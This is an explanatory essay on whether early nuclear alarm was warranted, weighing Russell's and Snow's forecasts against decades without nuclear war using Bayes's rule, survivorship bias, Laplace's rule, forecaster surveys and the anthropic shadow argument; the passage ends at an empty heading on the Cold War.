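# Humanity's survival as evidence on whether early nuclear alarm was warranted

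## The question and the ideas it needs

In August 1945 the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with two atomic bombs. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since. Over roughly the next fifteen years, as the Soviet Union and then other countries built their own bombs, many scientists, writers and officials came to believe that nuclear weapons made catastrophe likely and near. Nuclear alarm refers to this belief, and the catastrophe they feared has not happened.

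It is hard to judge early nuclear alarm by comparing the forecasts with the decades without nuclear war that followed, for two reasons. The people who raised the alarm often forecast different events, sometimes with conditions that others left out when quoting them. And one of those events, human extinction, would have left nobody to check the forecast.

### What the warnings said

Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher and mathematician who later helped found the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, began writing about the bomb within days of Hiroshima. In *The Atomic Bomb*, Russell (1945) told readers of a Glasgow newspaper that mankind would either perish altogether or have to acquire "some slight degree of common sense". He gave no date or probability, and some people survive the war he described. It destroys the large cities, laboratories and seats of government on both sides but leaves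 small farming communities living on local produce.

By 1958, when both superpowers had hydrogen bombs, Bertrand Russell was giving the human race an even chance of surviving another forty years, according to an Associated Press item reprinted in International Socialist Review (1958). In a letter of August 1959, quoted in the Russell Archives' catalogue entry *BRACERS Record Detail for 131490* (2017), he denied having called extinction by the end of the century the most likely outcome and said he had called the chances even. He was more pessimistic a few months after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. In Playboy's interview *Bertrand Russell* (1963), he put the odds at about three to one against humanity's surviving the century. If the risk is the same every year, an even chance of extinction within forty years comes to about 1.7 per cent a year, and three to one against survival over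 the thirty-seven years then left in the century comes to about 3.7 per cent a year.

The novelist C. P. Snow, who had trained as a scientist and spent twenty years as a government official, was far more confident. "Within, at the most, ten years, some of those bombs are going off," he told an American audience in December 1960, and he called this a certainty. Russell (1961), in *Civil disobedience*, quoted the line from *The Times* as an unconditional prediction. But in the full address, *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, Snow said this was certain only if the powers did not agree to limit nuclear arms, starting with a token agreement to stop testing. Without an agreement, he said, the Soviet-American race would speed up, other countries would join it, and then the bombs would go off.

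Events did not fully follow either course. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests everywhere except underground, but the arms race continued and China tested its first bomb in 1964. So the ten years to 1970 count against Snow's prediction, though less than they would if he had said only what Russell quoted. His reasoning also had a gap unrelated to treaties. He argued that if enough states make enough weapons, some will blow up through accident, folly or madness. That is a reason to expect an explosion eventually, but not to expect one within ten years rather than fifty.

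Russell's 1961 article also quotes Oskar Morgenstern, an economist and American defence expert, who thought thermonuclear war distinctly more probable than not. The sentence Russell quotes gives no date, which makes the forecast hard to prove wrong. Not everyone who worked on the subject shared the alarm. RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, reports that most critics of defence policy in the West agreed with its defenders that a general thermonuclear war was extremely unlikely.

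### Three questions in one

Asking whether the alarm was warranted means asking how likely nuclear war was, how likely extinction was if a war came, and whether the fear was reasonable given the evidence at the time. The answers can differ because war might have been likely but extinction very unlikely, and the fear might have been reasonable even though the danger turned out to be small.

Snow's forecast bears only on the likelihood of war, and only loosely, since one bomb exploding by accident in a depot would have fulfilled it. Scholars still disagree about this likelihood. *What Are the Odds* (2018) describes a long-standing split between nuclear optimists and pessimists, and estimates a more than 50 per cent chance of nuclear war over the historical period it covers. Martin Hellman, a cryptographer who turned to the risk analysis of deterrence, puts the chance that deterrence fails at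 something like 1 per cent a year. That is not hugely below Russell's yearly figures, though Russell was estimating the chance of extinction.

The difference matters because extinction requires a war that kills everyone, so its probability is the chance of war multiplied by the chance that a war would kill everyone. Russell's even chance of extinction therefore committed him to at least an even chance of war. If he thought a nuclear war had a two in three chance of killing everyone, he had to put the chance of war at 75 per cent. His 1963 odds are harder to reconcile with the rest of what he said. They require war to be at least 75 per cent likely and a war, once begun, to be at least 75 per cent likely to kill everyone. Yet when Playboy's interviewer asked about the destruction, Russell estimated that a war would kill at least half the people of America and Russia and everyone in Western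 Europe and Britain. This was a minimum, not his best guess, but it would leave most of the world's population alive.

Official estimates of the time also stopped well short of extinction. *National Security and Economy in the 1960's*, a study paper for the US Congress, cites a 1959 calculation that an attack on the United States with 263 bombs totaling 1,446 megatons would kill 50 million people, seriously injure 20 million, and damage or destroy about half the country's homes. The deaths would have amounted to over a quarter of the population. According to the paper, the largest attack possible in the 1960s would be substantially bigger.

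Whether the fear was reasonable depends on the evidence available when people raised the alarm, not on what happened afterwards. A forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance of rain on good data has not made a mistake if the day stays dry. Even people on Russell's side can forget this. Ray Perkins (2014), in *Accidental Nuclear War and Russell's “Early Warning”*, reviewed Eric Schlosser's history of American nuclear accidents and concluded that we now know Russell's warnings to have been "wholly justified at the time". But most of Schlosser's material came from files that the US government declassified after the Cold War. Although those accidents are evidence of how dangerous the period was, they cannot have been Russell's reasons, because he had never heard of most of them.

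Perkins gives better support in a footnote. In December 1960 Russell wrote to *The Guardian* about an incident that October, when the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland mistook the moon for a Soviet missile attack. He also knew a study of accidental war from Ohio State University. The warrant for his alarm has to rest on specific evidence like this that was public at the time. How much such close calls prove is a separate question.

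### The simple inference and the simple retort

In most arguments about what humanity's survival shows, one side reasons that we are still here, so the fears were overblown, and the other answers that if the fears had been right, nobody would be here to say so.

Playboy's interviewer put a version of this inference to Russell. In October 1961 Russell had told a rally in Trafalgar Square that it would take luck for even one person there to survive the next twelve months. The year had passed, and the interviewer asked whether he would like to revise his estimate. Russell replied that they had been "extremely lucky so far". Russell had also called nuclear war a statistical near-certainty in 1957. A generation later the historian E. P. Thompson conceded in *From Protest to Survival* that thirty years had gone by without it, but said he could scarcely see the next thirty passing without it either,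 unless something dramatic resolved the world's predicament. Those thirty years have also passed without nuclear war.

Luck is a legitimate explanation for survival, because unlikely things happen. A person who survives one round of Russian roulette has learned very little about whether the gun was loaded. But luck becomes a less plausible explanation each time someone appeals to it, and there is a rule for calculating how much less.

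### Bayes's rule

The rule compares two hypotheses in the light of a piece of evidence. It starts from the prior, the probability that a person gives a hypothesis before taking the evidence into account, and ends with the posterior, the probability after doing so. In between comes the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. With probabilities written as odds, so that 75 per cent becomes 3 to 1, the rule is a single multiplication:

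posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Russell's 1958 estimate supplies the alarmed hypothesis, that humanity had an even chance of being extinct by 1998. The calm hypothesis is that the risk was negligible. The simplifying assumption is that any nuclear war would have killed everyone. The evidence is that people were alive in 1998, which was practically certain under the calm hypothesis and had a probability of one half under the alarmed one. The likelihood ratio of alarm to calm is therefore 1 to 2. Somebody who began undecided, at odds of 1 to 1, ends at 1 to 2, which is a probability of one third for the alarmed hypothesis. Somebody who began at 9 to 1 in favour of alarm ends at 9 to 2, so their probability falls only from 90 per cent to about 82 per cent.

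The quiet decades count much more heavily against Snow's forecast. If we read his certainty as 99 per cent and grant that his conditions held, ten years without an explosion had a probability of 1 per cent on his view and close to 100 per cent on the calm one, a likelihood ratio of 1 to 100. The undecided person's confidence in Snow's view drops to about 1 per cent, and that of the person who began at 9 to 1 in his favour drops to about 8 per cent. So the simple inference is strong against a confident forecast with a short deadline but rather weak against an even chance spread over forty years, and it is a mistake to treat "the fears" as one.

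People who make the simple retort are disputing the likelihood ratio. In 1998 anybody able to look would have found humanity alive, whether the risk had been large or small. If the evidence is that somebody looked and found humanity alive, given that there was somebody to look, its probability is 1 under both hypotheses. The likelihood ratio is then also 1, so the prior odds don't change. On this view, survival would not reduce even confidence like Snow's, provided that it was confidence in extinction. Much in the nuclear case depends on whether this is the right way to describe the evidence.

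The retort also has a more modest reading. In the blog post *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, Dynomight (2024) imagines a person who takes up chainsaw juggling, gets through a few months of weekends unhurt and announces that the hobby is perfectly safe. A friend points out that if the juggler had died, the juggler would not be here. Dynomight thinks the friend has a point, but a different one from the one the words suggest. On this reading, there were strong reasons beforehand to think chainsaw juggling dangerous, and a few lucky months are too little evidence to outweigh them. This argument rests on a high prior probability of danger and a weak likelihood ratio, and it would hold equally well if the worst possible accident were the loss of a finger.

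### Missing planes and missing observers

The stronger retort points to a kind of error that statisticians know well. During the Second World War, analysts counted the bullet holes on each part of the fuselage of bombers that had returned from missions. They were deciding where to add armour, which was too heavy to put everywhere. Sandberg's *Observer selection effects* retells the advice of Abraham Wald, a statistician at the wartime Statistical Research Group, to put the armour where the returning planes had no holes.

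Suppose, using made-up numbers, that enemy fire hits a hundred planes in the engine and a hundred in the tail, and that forty of the first group and ninety-five of the second get home. The ground crew sees more than twice as many damaged tails as damaged engines and concludes that the tail needs protecting. The engine looks safe because most of the planes hit there never returned. Survivorship bias is the mistake of treating cases that came through a filter as typical of all the cases that entered it. Sandberg gives hedge funds as another example. If the firms that sell them quietly close the failures, they can truthfully advertise excellent results for the funds that remain.

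Wald could correct the error because he had information from outside the sample. The air force knew how many planes had taken off, and it was reasonable to assume that gunners were not aiming at tails. Ordinary sampling bias usually allows a similar correction. *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* describes a catch of a hundred fish, all longer than six inches. The catch would be good evidence that the pond has no small fish if the net sampled the pond at random, but it is no evidence if the net lets smaller fish through. The fisherman can inspect the mesh or use a finer net.

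An observation selection effect is harder to correct, because the filter acts on the person gathering the evidence. *Observation Selection Effect*, an encyclopedia entry by steven0461 and Kaj_Sotala, defines both kinds of effect. A selection effect exists when some property of a thing is correlated with its being in the sample, as when a telephone poll misses people without telephones. An observation selection effect exists when the property is correlated with there being an observer at all. Sandberg's example is ancestry. Every human being descends from an unbroken line of organisms that goes back to the first cells and came through at least five mass extinctions, although 99.9 per cent of all species have died out. It would be a mistake to infer that lineages are hard to kill, because anyone able to look up their own lineage was bound to find a surviving one. A better instrument would not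 change that, since someone has to be alive to read it.

In the bomber case, this would put the analyst on a single plane, with no airfield and no list of departures. Sandberg thinks that nuclear history is partly like this. For simplicity, he supposes that a nuclear war would leave no observers. Observers in surviving worlds would then see a past that looks safer than it was, an effect called the anthropic shadow. The effect depends heavily on that supposition. The war that Russell described in 1945 would have left scattered farming communities, and people in them would have known that it had happened.

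## What decades without nuclear war show before any correction for selection

If a nuclear war would have left people to record it, as Russell expected in 1945, then the years without one are ordinary evidence, like a run of years without a flood. A short calculation shows how strong that evidence is.

Call the annual risk p. Here it is the chance that some state uses a nuclear weapon in war in a given year, and for the moment it stays the same every year. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n years in a row is

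(1 − p)^n

Sixty-four years passed between the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 and October 2026. If the annual risk of nuclear war were 1 per cent, the chance of 64 years without one would be 0.99^64, or about 53 per cent. If the annual risk were 0.1 per cent, the chance would be about 94 per cent. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.8 to 1 in favour of the lower risk. Somebody who thought the two equally probable in 1962 should now give the higher one a probability of about 36 per cent. Counting from August 1945 gives 81 years and raises the ratio to about 2.1 to 1, though only the United States had nuclear weapons for the first four of those years.

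Astronomers use the same calculation for strange events seen only once. *Black Swans in Astronomical Data* (Kipping, 2021) gives the chance of no repeat during a time t as e^(−λt), where λ is the average rate of events. For small risks this is almost identical to (1 − p)^n. A quiet spell becomes improbable, and therefore informative, once it is much longer than the average gap between events. At 1 per cent a year the average gap is a hundred years, so 64 quiet years are unsurprising.

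Nassim Taleb, a writer on risk and probability, offers a rule of thumb in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) that one should wait three times the average gap between events before claiming that they have become rarer. If their rate had not changed, the chance of seeing none in that time would be about 5 per cent. For an annual risk of nuclear war of 1 per cent, the wait is 300 years. Counting from 1962, nobody could reject that figure on that record alone until 2262.

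### Which alarms the record refutes

A confident forecast with a short deadline, such as Snow's, fares much worse. If the chance of nuclear war within ten years is 95 per cent, ten years without one have a probability of 5 per cent, compared with about 90 per cent if the annual risk is 1 per cent, so they favour the 1 per cent estimate by about 18 to 1. Spread evenly, a 95 per cent chance within ten years is a risk of about 26 per cent a year. If that rate had continued to 2026, the probability of no nuclear war would be less than one in a hundred million.

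The table applies the calculation to several forecasts from the early nuclear age and to Hellman's later figure for the failure of deterrence. Russell gave odds of extinction, so his figures are minimums for the risk of war.

| Annual risk | Whose view it roughly matches | Chance of 64 quiet years | How much the quiet years favour a 0.1% risk over it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | an optimist's | 94% | (same view) |
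| 1% | Hellman's | 53% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 1.7% | Russell's in 1958 | 33% | 2.8 to 1 |
| 3.7% | Russell's in 1963 | 9% | about 10 to 1 |
| 26% | 95% within ten years | under 1 in 100 million | over 100 million to 1 |

The decades without nuclear war all but rule out the odds in the last row and count heavily against Russell's 1963 odds. They count somewhat against his 1958 odds and very little against alarm based on a risk of 1 per cent a year. That risk is still alarming, since it means a 63 per cent chance of nuclear war in a century. Even the optimist's figure of one in a thousand a year adds up over the long term, as Bunn (2026) warns in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*. By the same formula, the chance of nuclear war at that rate reaches 50 per cent after about 690 years.

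Some influential people held views like the one in the last row. The mathematician John von Neumann, who helped develop the atomic bomb, was certain that the United States and the Soviet Union would fight an open nuclear war, according to Scientific American's *Why game theory could be critical in a nuclear war*. In 1950 he reportedly argued for bombing the Soviet Union that same day. The Cold War ended about forty years later without a nuclear war.

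How much ten years without nuclear war should lower confidence in the 95 per cent forecast depends on the prior. Saying that the forecast now has a 5 per cent chance of being right leaves the prior out, a mistake that *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) also finds in the press and among scientists. If the only alternative is that nuclear war was impossible, someone who gave the forecast a 50 per cent chance at the start should give it just under 5 per cent after ten quiet years, which is probably why the mistake is so common. Someone who began at 99 per cent should still be at 83 per cent. If that person expects the same 95 per cent chance of war in every decade, a second quiet decade brings them down to about 20 per cent and a third to about 1 per cent. So somebody as sure as von Neumann could have kept most of that confidence in 1960 without breaking any rule of probability, but not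 in 1980.

### Why the same record moves some people more than others

So far each hypothesis has been a single number. In practice people are unsure of the number, and how unsure they are matters a great deal.

Dynomight also works through a nuclear example. In it, someone in October 1962 thinks the Cuban crisis has a 25 per cent chance of escalating to nuclear war, which is lower than Kennedy's own estimate, and that a crisis that serious has a 4 per cent chance of happening in any year. Multiplying the two gives an annual risk of 1 per cent. After six decades without a nuclear war, the estimate falls to 0.637 per cent if the person started with a broad prior, meaning they thought the true risk might well be far above or below 1 per cent. With a narrow prior, tightly bunched around 1 per cent, it falls only to 0.986 per cent.

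A simpler version with two possible values shows why. Ann thinks the annual risk is either 0.1 or 1.9 per cent, with equal probability, so her average is 1 per cent. Sixty-four years without nuclear war have a 94 per cent chance on the first value and a 29 per cent chance on the second. She therefore shifts strongly towards the low value, and her average drops to about 0.53 per cent. Ben's average is also 1 per cent, but he thinks the risk is either 0.9 or 1.1 per cent, with equal probability. The same 64 years have a 56 per cent chance on the first value and a 49 per cent chance on the second, so they hardly help him choose. Even if they did, his average could not fall below 0.9 per cent, the lowest risk he considers possible. It drops only to about 0.99 per cent.

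If someone's prior for the annual risk of nuclear war has mean m and variance V (a measure of its spread), one year without nuclear war lowers the mean by exactly V ÷ (1 − m). Someone certain that the annual risk is 1 per cent has a variance of zero, so their estimate will still be 1 per cent after a thousand years without nuclear war.

Two points are a caricature of anyone's uncertainty, so it is worth checking the result with something smoother. Statisticians often describe uncertainty about a probability with a Beta distribution, which has two settings, a and b. It works like an imaginary past record. A person with this prior reasons as if they had already watched a + b years and seen a nuclear war begin in a of them. Their estimate of the annual risk starts at a ÷ (a + b), and after n quiet years it is

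a ÷ (a + b + n)

If the imaginary record is one war in 100 years, the estimate starts at 1 per cent and falls to 1 ÷ 164, or 0.61 per cent, after 64 real years without a nuclear war. If the record is 45 wars in 4,500 years, the estimate also starts at 1 per cent but falls only to 45 ÷ 4,564, or 0.986 per cent. These results are very close to Dynomight's two figures. The narrow prior changes so little because holding it in 1962 was equivalent to having several thousand years of experience with nuclear weapons. The world had seventeen years of experience by then, and the 1 per cent came from multiplying two guesses.

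The broad prior is therefore more reasonable, and for people who held it, the quiet decades cut the estimate by about a third. An even broader prior would cut it further. With a prior equivalent to an imaginary record of a tenth of a war in ten years, the estimate still starts at 1 per cent but falls to 0.14 per cent. Anyone who says the record proves the risk is tiny is relying on a prior like this, which already had most of its probability close to zero.

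### Laplace's rule

One way to avoid choosing a prior is to claim complete ignorance. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treated every value of the unknown probability, from 0 to 1, as equally likely at the start. This leads to his rule of succession: after n trials in which an event has happened s times, the chance that it happens on the next trial is

(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

*A Natural Law of Succession* retells Laplace's own example of the rule of succession. After 1,826,213 days on which the sun rose, the rule gives a 1 in 1,826,215 chance that it won't rise tomorrow. After 64 years without nuclear war, the same rule gives a 1 in 66 chance, or about 1.5 per cent, that one will occur in the next year.

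This is higher than the figure that Dynomight's broad-minded person reaches, because Laplace's prior is the Beta prior with one war in two imaginary years. It gives a 50 per cent chance of nuclear war in the first year, which only Russell's Trafalgar Square speech comes close to matching. The decades without nuclear war have lowered this to 1.5 per cent, which is roughly the one imaginary war divided by the number of years. The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed another standard prior for ignorance, with half a war in one imaginary year, which gives 0.77 per cent. The choice between such priors can therefore double or halve the estimate.

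Laplace knew that his sunrise figure left out everything astronomers understood about the solar system. The nuclear figure likewise leaves out treaties, hotlines and the number of states with bombs. Choosing starting probabilities that assume nothing is also difficult. In an online discussion of the war in Ukraine, Peter and Josh objected to treating the possible outcomes of nuclear use as equally likely, because the answer depends on how one divides them up. If "contained on one battlefield", "contained in one region" and "contained in Ukraine" are listed as separate outcomes, large-scale war looks unlikely before any evidence is considered.

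### If the risk changed over time

All of this assumes that 1955 was as dangerous as 1995, which hardly anyone believes. If the risk varied from year to year, the chance of decades without nuclear war is the product of each year's chance of avoiding one, and the evidence has to be weighed separately for each period.

Suppose an alarmed view put the annual risk of nuclear war at 5 per cent throughout the 1950s and 0.1 per cent from 1960 on, while a calm view put it at 0.1 per cent all along. The two views agree about every year since 1960, so only the 1950s can distinguish them. The probability of ten years without nuclear war is 60 per cent on the alarmed view and 99 per cent on the calm one, a likelihood ratio of about 1.7 to 1 in favour of the calm view. The whole record to 2026 is therefore only weak evidence against the alarmed view, even though that view implied a 40 per cent chance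 of nuclear war during the 1950s.

The absence of nuclear war after 1990 can be evidence about the danger in 1955 if the danger had the same cause in both periods. Snow argued from such a cause, the number of weapons and of states holding them. That cause persisted well beyond the years he was writing about, and the number of nuclear states grew, so the later decades are evidence against an argument like his. They are much weaker evidence against someone who worried in 1955 about the early hydrogen bombs and the leaders then in charge of them.

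The Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has published since 1947, gives some evidence of how the danger has changed. Midnight stands for nuclear war. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, thinks the Clock captures the broad trends, from two minutes to midnight in 1953, after the American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests, to seventeen minutes in 1991. He also cautions against treating it as a measurement, because nobody has defined its scale and it cannot show short bursts of danger. By the Clock, for example, the Cuban missile crisis happened while the risk was falling.

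It is equally hard to infer from the long quiet that the risk has fallen. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), Aaron Clauset simulated histories in which the rate of large wars never changed and compared them with the real record from 1823 to 2003. Most of the simulated histories contained a stretch at least as peaceful as the 64 years from 1940, and he concludes that fifty years or more with few large wars is typical even at a constant rate. His data cover interstate wars in general, so they are not direct evidence about nuclear use, but they show how easily a long calm can occur without any fall in the underlying risk.

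### What forecasters think now

The record is consistent with an annual risk of anything from 0.1 per cent or less to well over 1 per cent, so informed people's current estimates are useful. The largest survey of specialists is by the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, for the chance that nuclear weapons will kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. In forecasts collected between March and May 2024, the median was 5 per cent among experts, 1 per cent among superforecasters and 10 per cent in a sample of the American public.

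Other estimates concern different events. As of November 2025, the median estimate of 441 people on the forecasting site Metaculus was 20 per cent for the question *Will a nuclear weapon be detonated as an act of war* by 2050, where a yes would require only one bomb. For Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a selected team estimated the chance that a full-scale exchange, with the United States and Russia each launching at least 100 warheads, would begin in 2022. In March 2026 the physicist David Gross told a conference in Germany that the annual risk of nuclear war was rising from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent, Scientific American reports.

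The last column of the table converts each estimate to a constant annual risk.

| Estimate | Event | Period | Probability | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, experts | over 10 million deaths | to 2045 | 5% | 0.24% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | over 10 million deaths | to 2045 | 1% | 0.05% |
| Metaculus, site users | any detonation in war | to 2050 | 20% | 0.9% |
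| Metaculus, selected team | full-scale US–Russian exchange | 2022 | 0.35% | 0.35% |
| Gross | nuclear war | each year | 2% | 2% |

The estimates differ partly because they define the event differently. The experts' 0.24 per cent and the site users' 0.9 per cent are compatible if about one nuclear use in four would go on to kill more than 10 million people. Gross's 2 per cent a year is harder to reconcile with them. He also said that humanity has a half-life of about 35 years, which is close to Russell's even chance over forty years. But a 35-year half-life follows from 2 per cent a year only if every nuclear war ends the species.

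The decades without nuclear war cannot settle the disagreement between these forecasters. A constant annual risk of 0.05 per cent gives 64 years without nuclear war a probability of 97 per cent, and a constant 2 per cent gives them 27 per cent, so the ratio between the two ends of the table is 3.5 to 1. Gross could object that even this ratio overstates the evidence against him, since he thinks the risk used to be lower. Reducing any of these estimates because of the long peace would count the same years twice. The forecasters already knew about the peace, and many of the less worried participants in the survey by Williams and colleagues cited the long-standing effectiveness of deterrence.

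Older surveys offer a rare chance to compare forecasts with what happened. In 2005 the office of US senator Richard Lugar asked 79 specialists in proliferation and national security how likely a nuclear attack was somewhere in the world within ten years, and the median answer was 20 per cent. No attack came, but that favours even a forecast of zero over the median by only 1.25 to 1. As Scouras points out, though, individual answers ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, and the respondents who were certain of an attack were wrong.

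In *Welcome to 2036*, Aylward, Engelke and colleagues (2026) report that 22 per cent of 447 strategists and foresight specialists expect somebody to use a nuclear weapon within ten years. This share of respondents could be far from the probability that any of them would give. If all 447 had put the chance at 40 per cent, the share expecting nuclear use would have been zero. The share predicting no use also rose from 52 to 78 per cent in a single year, a much larger change than one more year without nuclear use could justify.

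Forecasters usually improve by finding out how often they were right, but they almost never get that feedback on nuclear war. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes eight forecasters with excellent records who estimated, in March 2022, the chance of dying in London from a Russian nuclear weapon during the following month. Their estimates ranged from 0.000000005 per cent to 0.02 per cent, about four million times higher, though all eight could draw on the same decades without nuclear war. In its own workshops on hypothetical crises, Carnegie Endowment attributed the wide spread of estimates mainly to disagreement about how escalation works, and years without nuclear war provide very little evidence about that.

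## The anthropic shadow argument

The calculations so far assume that a nuclear war would have left somebody to record it, which is false if the war would have killed everyone. The anthropic shadow argument is an attempt to work out how much difference this makes. It was developed for volcanoes and asteroids, and other people later applied it to the Cold War.

### Where the idea came from

The philosopher John Leslie examined the science and ethics of human extinction in *The End of the World* (1996). He had been publishing on the subject since at least May 1989, when his article "Risking the world's end" appeared in the Bulletin of the Canadian Nuclear Society, according to the references in *Universal Doomsday* (2013). Much of the debate around his work concerns the Doomsday Argument, which *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology* explains with urns full of numbered balls. Suppose one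 urn holds ten balls and another holds a million, and somebody draws number 7 without knowing which urn it came from. The draw favours the small urn by 100,000 to 1. Similarly, the argument goes, people who find themselves early in the order of human births should raise their estimate of the chance that humanity will be short-lived.

In the Doomsday Argument, the evidence is a person's place in the order of births, while the shadow argument concerns what a person could possibly find in the past. Both depend on observation selection effects, the subject of Bostrom's book *Anthropic bias* (2002).

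Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, applied the idea to fears that a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States might destroy the Earth, for instance by triggering vacuum decay, a collapse of space into a lower-energy state that would spread at the speed of light. They thought that life's survival on Earth through nearly four billion years of similar collisions caused by cosmic rays gave a false sense of security. Even if vacuum decay sterilised the typical cosmic neighbourhood every 10,000 years (every 1,000 in the shorter version that *Nature* printed), anyone able to ask about the risk would be living somewhere it had missed. They add that if this hypothesis were true, "future prospects would be bleak."

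They avoided the problem by using the date the Earth formed. If sterilising catastrophes were frequent, few planets that formed late would last long enough to produce observers, so most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Tegmark and Bostrom took an estimate of when habitable planets form, reduced the share of later ones to allow for a given rate of catastrophe, and calculated the chance that an observer's planet would have formed as late as ours. That chance is below one in a thousand if catastrophes are, on average, less than 1.1 billion years apart. They concluded that such catastrophes strike a habitable planet at most about once in a billion years.

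This works because the Earth's late formation is more probable in a safe universe than in a dangerous one, even among planets with observers. The Earth's being intact is not evidence of safety in the same way, because observers would find their planet intact in either universe. However, Tegmark and Bostrom say that their limit does not generally cover disasters that become possible only with certain technologies, such as nuclear annihilation.

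### The 2010 model

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) named the argument in *Anthropic Shadow* and gave it a formula. Their example is an eruption on the scale of Toba, a supervolcano in Sumatra that erupted about 74,000 years ago and may have cut the human population to around a thousand. They suppose that the chance of such an eruption, P, is 0.5 in each million years of human evolution, and that humanity's chance of surviving one, Q, is 0.1.

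Imagine a thousand planets, each with its own population of early humans. Eruptions strike 500 of the planets and wipe out the populations on 450 of them. After a million years, people live on the other 550 planets, and on 50 of those they can find an eruption in the geological record. That is about 9 per cent, although eruptions struck half of all the planets.

In general, the chance of no catastrophe is 1 − P, and the chance of a catastrophe that humanity survives is P × Q. In the remaining cases nobody is left to look. Bayes's rule then gives the probability that the catastrophe happened, given that people exist now:

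PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

Ćirković and colleagues divide P by this posterior to get what they call the overconfidence parameter. The P on top cancels, which leaves

(1 − P + PQ) ÷ Q

Their numbers give 0.55 ÷ 0.1, or 5.5, which they take to mean that the eruption's actual probability is 5.5 times the survivors' initial estimate.

The table keeps P at 0.5 and makes the catastrophe progressively more lethal.

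| Q, the chance of surviving | Surviving worlds with the catastrophe in their past | Overconfidence factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 5.5 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 50.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 500.5 |

As Q falls toward zero, the numerator approaches 1 − P and the denominator shrinks to zero, so the factor grows without limit. When Q is exactly zero, no surviving world has the catastrophe in its past. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that probability estimates based on history deserve no confidence for events that would certainly end humanity. The factor also depends on P. When Q is 0.1, it is 1 for a catastrophe that was certain to happen and almost 10 for a very rare one.

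The 5.5 is easily overinterpreted. The 9 per cent behind it is an average over many surviving worlds, and people on any one planet find either one eruption or none. It misleads only those who treat surviving histories as a fair sample of what volcanoes do. People who already knew that P was 0.5 would rightly think that their own planet had probably escaped so far, and they would still expect a 50 per cent chance of an eruption in the next million years. The model assumes a known P and predicts what survivors will find. In the nuclear case, people know what the survivors found and want to know P. Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that survival still counts as evidence about it.

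### A series of possible disasters

Ćirković and colleagues also sketch a version of the model with N periods. In each period there is a chance α of a disaster, and each disaster has a chance β of being lethal, so β is the same as 1 − Q. The chance that an observer exists and has exactly k disasters in the past is

(number of ways to place k disasters in N periods) × α^k × (1 − α)^(N − k) × (1 − β)^k

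If people survived several disasters, the disasters can't usually be lethal, so high values of β become less probable. If there were no disasters, the record gives no information about β.

With no disasters, k is zero and the formula reduces to (1 − α)^N, the ordinary calculation's expression for quiet years. The shadow appears only when this is divided by the chance that any observer exists, (1 − αβ)^N. If every disaster is lethal, β is 1, the two expressions are identical, and the division gives 1 whatever the risk. The million-year example includes this division because it counts only planets with people on them. Much of the dispute about the Cold War is over whether the same division is legitimate there.

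### Severity, time and craters

Whether a catastrophe lies in the anthropic shadow depends on its date as well as its severity. Life could have had time to recover from an enormous impact a billion years ago and produce people, but not from the same impact a million years ago. Ćirković and colleagues draw this as a diagram with time on one axis and severity on the other. A sloping line separates the catastrophes that are compatible with human beings existing now from those that aren't, which make up the anthropic shadow. The closer a catastrophe is to the present, the milder it must have been to be compatible with our existence.

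As a possible illustration, Ćirković and colleagues plot the craters in the Earth Impact Database by size and age. Hardly any craters are both very large and recent, and the only clear outlier is Chicxulub, left by the impact 65 million years ago that many scientists blame for the end of the dinosaurs. Nobody will ever find the trace of an object 100 kilometres wide that hit the Earth in the last million years, because nobody would have survived to find it. Ćirković and colleagues point out that the lack of such a trace therefore does not make these impacts vanishingly improbable.

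That reasoning is sound for an object of that size, but the crater plot adds little to it, because rarity alone would leave the same gap. If very large impacts happen once in 100 million years on average, there is a 90 per cent chance of none in the last ten million, whether or not one would have killed our ancestors. The paper concedes in a footnote that searching the sky for dangerous objects now matters more than counting craters for estimating the danger. Telescopes can find an asteroid before it hits anything, so the shadow has much less effect on telescope surveys.

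### What the 2010 paper covers

Ćirković and colleagues give global nuclear war as an example of an existential risk, meaning one that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. They classify it as man-made and say they will focus mainly on natural risks. They list asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, exploding stars and very strong solar flares as subject to the shadow. They say it is generally difficult to learn anything about man-made hazards from the statistics of deep history. They discuss one exception, a physics disaster of the kind people feared at Brookhaven, which might also occur naturally.

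So the paper doesn't estimate how far the years since 1945 understate the danger of nuclear war. It does give three conditions for expecting the bias: the hazard must have been able to destroy our species or its ancestors, it must be uncertain enough, and estimates of its frequency must come largely from the Earth's record. Nuclear war is plainly uncertain enough, but whether it could have destroyed the species is disputed.

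Whether an estimate meets the condition about the Earth's record depends on how it was made. An estimate based on counting quiet years meets it fully. One based on how often warning systems fail, and on what officers are supposed to do when they fail, meets it only in part. Similarly, Ćirković and colleagues argue that the Earth's survival is poor evidence that black holes rarely hit planets, but that knowledge of the stars near the Sun is good evidence because it does not come from the Earth's history.

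### From volcanoes to the Cold War

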